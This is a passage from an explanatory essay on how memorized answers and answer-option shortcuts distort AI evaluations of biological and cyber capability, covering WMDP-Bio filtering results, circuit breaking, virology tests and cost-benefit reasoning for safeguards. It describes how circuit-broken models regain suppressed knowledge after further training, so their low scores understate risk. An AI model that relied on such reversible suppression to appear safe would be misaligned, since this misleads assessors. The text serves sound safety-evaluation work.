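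These recalled fixes make the model look better at protecting new code than it would be. They could also lead a user to overestimate the benefits of a model whose risks come from other sources. But a remembered fix also contains information about the flaw it repaired. GPT-4.1 did much better on CyberGym when it was given the fix and other details of the flaw, and a remembered fix might similarly help a model attack software that nobody has updated.

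### Passing a biology test from the answer options

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without recalling the answer or working it out. WMDP-Bio, a widely used public test, has 1,273 four-option questions on biology that experts chose as a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing.

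To find questions with such shortcuts, the researchers showed three models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, which the researchers removed, leaving 868. If each model had been right independently of the others, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they must have been responding to many of the same features of the options. Leaked answers can't easily explain the overlap, because one model's training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

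The filter may also have removed some sound questions. If only one option is a true statement about the subject, an expert could pick it without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, likewise notes that it matters how a model answers correctly from the options alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version. They dropped 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076. The prompt contains only the question, and the model's choice is whichever of the four answers it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. The model can't compare the options this way, but ranking four given answers is still easier than writing one unaided.

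Shortcuts probably matter less for stronger models, since guessing can add little to the score of a model that knows most of the answers. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores of 85.2% on WMDP-Bio and 80.1% on 811 paraphrased questions.

### Models that never saw the dangerous texts

O'Brien and colleagues used these tests to compare models trained with and without texts about the subject. Their comparison applies counterfactual memorization to a whole subject instead of a single document. It also largely avoids the problem of duplicates, because the filter is meant to remove every text on the subject, including copies.

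The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or 8 or 9% of documents. The weak filter restored some of these documents for the last stage of training if a second program classified them as harmless.

| Training data | All WMDP-Bio questions | The 405 questions with shortcuts | The other 868 |
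|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

We can roughly correct these scores for guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, the unfiltered model appears to answer 37% of the whole test without guessing, but only 24% of the 868 questions without obvious shortcuts. The filtered models' figure for those 868 questions is 12 or 13%. They scored at about chance level on the fill-in version, so the 12 or 13% probably came mostly from remaining clues in the options.

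So the filtered models could infer very little of this knowledge from the rest of their training data. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by only about 2 points, so an unfamiliar question format doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores.

A larger model might well infer more. The filter was also broad. In one evaluation, only 44% of the documents its list flagged were about the target subject. The filtered models therefore had less ordinary biology to reason from, though O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss in other subjects. We can't tell from their experiment what a strong model could work out if it were trained on all the biology texts except the dangerous ones.

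The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models performed well when they were given the abstract, which supplied the missing information. A test without documents would therefore underestimate what such a model can do with a search tool. But the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract, so success shows reading comprehension, not laboratory skill. They also point out that a person with the same search tool might not need the model.

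A model can also score low while still having the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking lowered the scores too, but the effect quickly wore off after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. An assessor who saw only the scores from before this extra training would have underestimated the risk of releasing the circuit-broken model to people who can retrain it.

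### Knowledge that is hard to look up

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed in 2025, tests practical knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments. Scientific papers usually leave out failed attempts, so this knowledge should be harder to find in print than the facts in WMDP. Some of it may still be in a model's training data, from manuals or online discussions.

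Anthropic reports an average expert score of 22.1%, compared with 48.3% for Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. Even if the models remembered much of this knowledge, that would be no reason to worry less, because recall adds the most to what a person can do when the information is hard to find by searching. But recalling leaked questions and answers would raise the score without helping anyone in a laboratory.

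A high score on the test does not show that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a whole project. Matching the experts' average is also no longer a demanding standard. The model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* roughly matched it on the text-only questions, even though it was no better than other open models.

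Altering published material doesn't always make recall less useful. Each question in ProtocolQA, another biology test, presents a published laboratory procedure with a step changed or removed, and the model must say how to correct it. A model that remembers the original can answer by comparing the two versions. To test understanding, researchers would need procedures that are new to the model, or changes that make the original step wrong.

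For the threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a design task with unpublished biological data. The model had to predict how well certain sequences would work and propose better ones. Its average was above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people who had done the same task, but below the best of them. Because the data were unpublished, the model couldn't have recalled the answers, so the result is good evidence of competence. It is only indirect evidence of risk, because Anthropic calls this skill necessary but insufficient for designing something dangerous.

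### Acting on a doubtful score

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which abilities call for which protections. Anthropic's thresholds depend on how much a model helps, whether it remembers its answers or works them out. Evidence of recall therefore shouldn't exempt a model from the threshold for known weapons, but it weakens the case that the model has crossed the threshold for new ones.

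Developers often take precautions before they are sure a model is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" Claude Opus 4 giving significant help with weapons, and OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident about the threshold for known weapons, but applied the protections anyway.

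The argument for treating a high score as real until someone shows otherwise is that the two mistakes have very different costs. Suppose $p$ is the probability that the dangerous skill is real, $L$ is the expected harm if it is real and the developer does nothing, and $C$ is the cost of a safeguard that would prevent the harm. The safeguard is worth having if

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

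If the harm would be twenty times as great as the burden of the safeguard, a 5% chance that the skill is real is enough to justify the safeguard. Recall detectors miss many cases and raise false alarms, so their results alone will rarely lower the probability below 5%.

The opposing argument is that safeguards have drawbacks too. Stopping a model from helping with security flaws also takes that help away from the people who repair them, and biologists need much of the same knowledge as an attacker. If leaked questions keep pushing scores over the thresholds, developers may stop taking the thresholds seriously. Once a model scores near the maximum, the test also can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

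How much these objections matter depends on the safeguard. Suppose an assessor thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance a model has a certain dangerous skill. A model with the skill passes the test 90% of the time. Because the questions have leaked, a model without it passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the skill is real is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%$$

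If only 2% of unskilled models would pass a clean test, the probability that a model that passes has the skill would be 92%. If $C/L$ is 5% for a filter on dangerous requests, the developer should use the filter after a pass on either test. If $C/L$ is 60% for withholding the model, only a pass on the clean test would justify withholding it. Developers can therefore adopt safeguards with a low $C/L$ on doubtful evidence while they run a better test, but they should have results from fresh or private tests before adopting those with a high $C/L$.

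Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make Mythos Preview generally available fits this reasoning. The company says its safety framework did not require this costly step. It based the decision largely on the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real software, which recall of old benchmark answers can't explain.

Full threat assessments still involve a lot of judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models provide much more information about biological threats, but that their measured help with the whole process is low and uncertain. It adds that only Anthropic currently runs trials with experts, and that other groups can't independently repeat them. More trials with a search-only group would help most with known dangers, because they measure what a model adds even when no one knows whether it recalled its answers or worked them out.

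*JavaVulBench* (2026) asks users to report one score on all its test cases and another on software flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The second score is meant to keep memorized answers from being mistaken for skill, but a risk assessor needs both. Even if the model remembered every answer, its score on older flaws helps estimate the danger to systems that nobody has updated, while the score on later flaws is better evidence of the danger to systems that are kept up to date.
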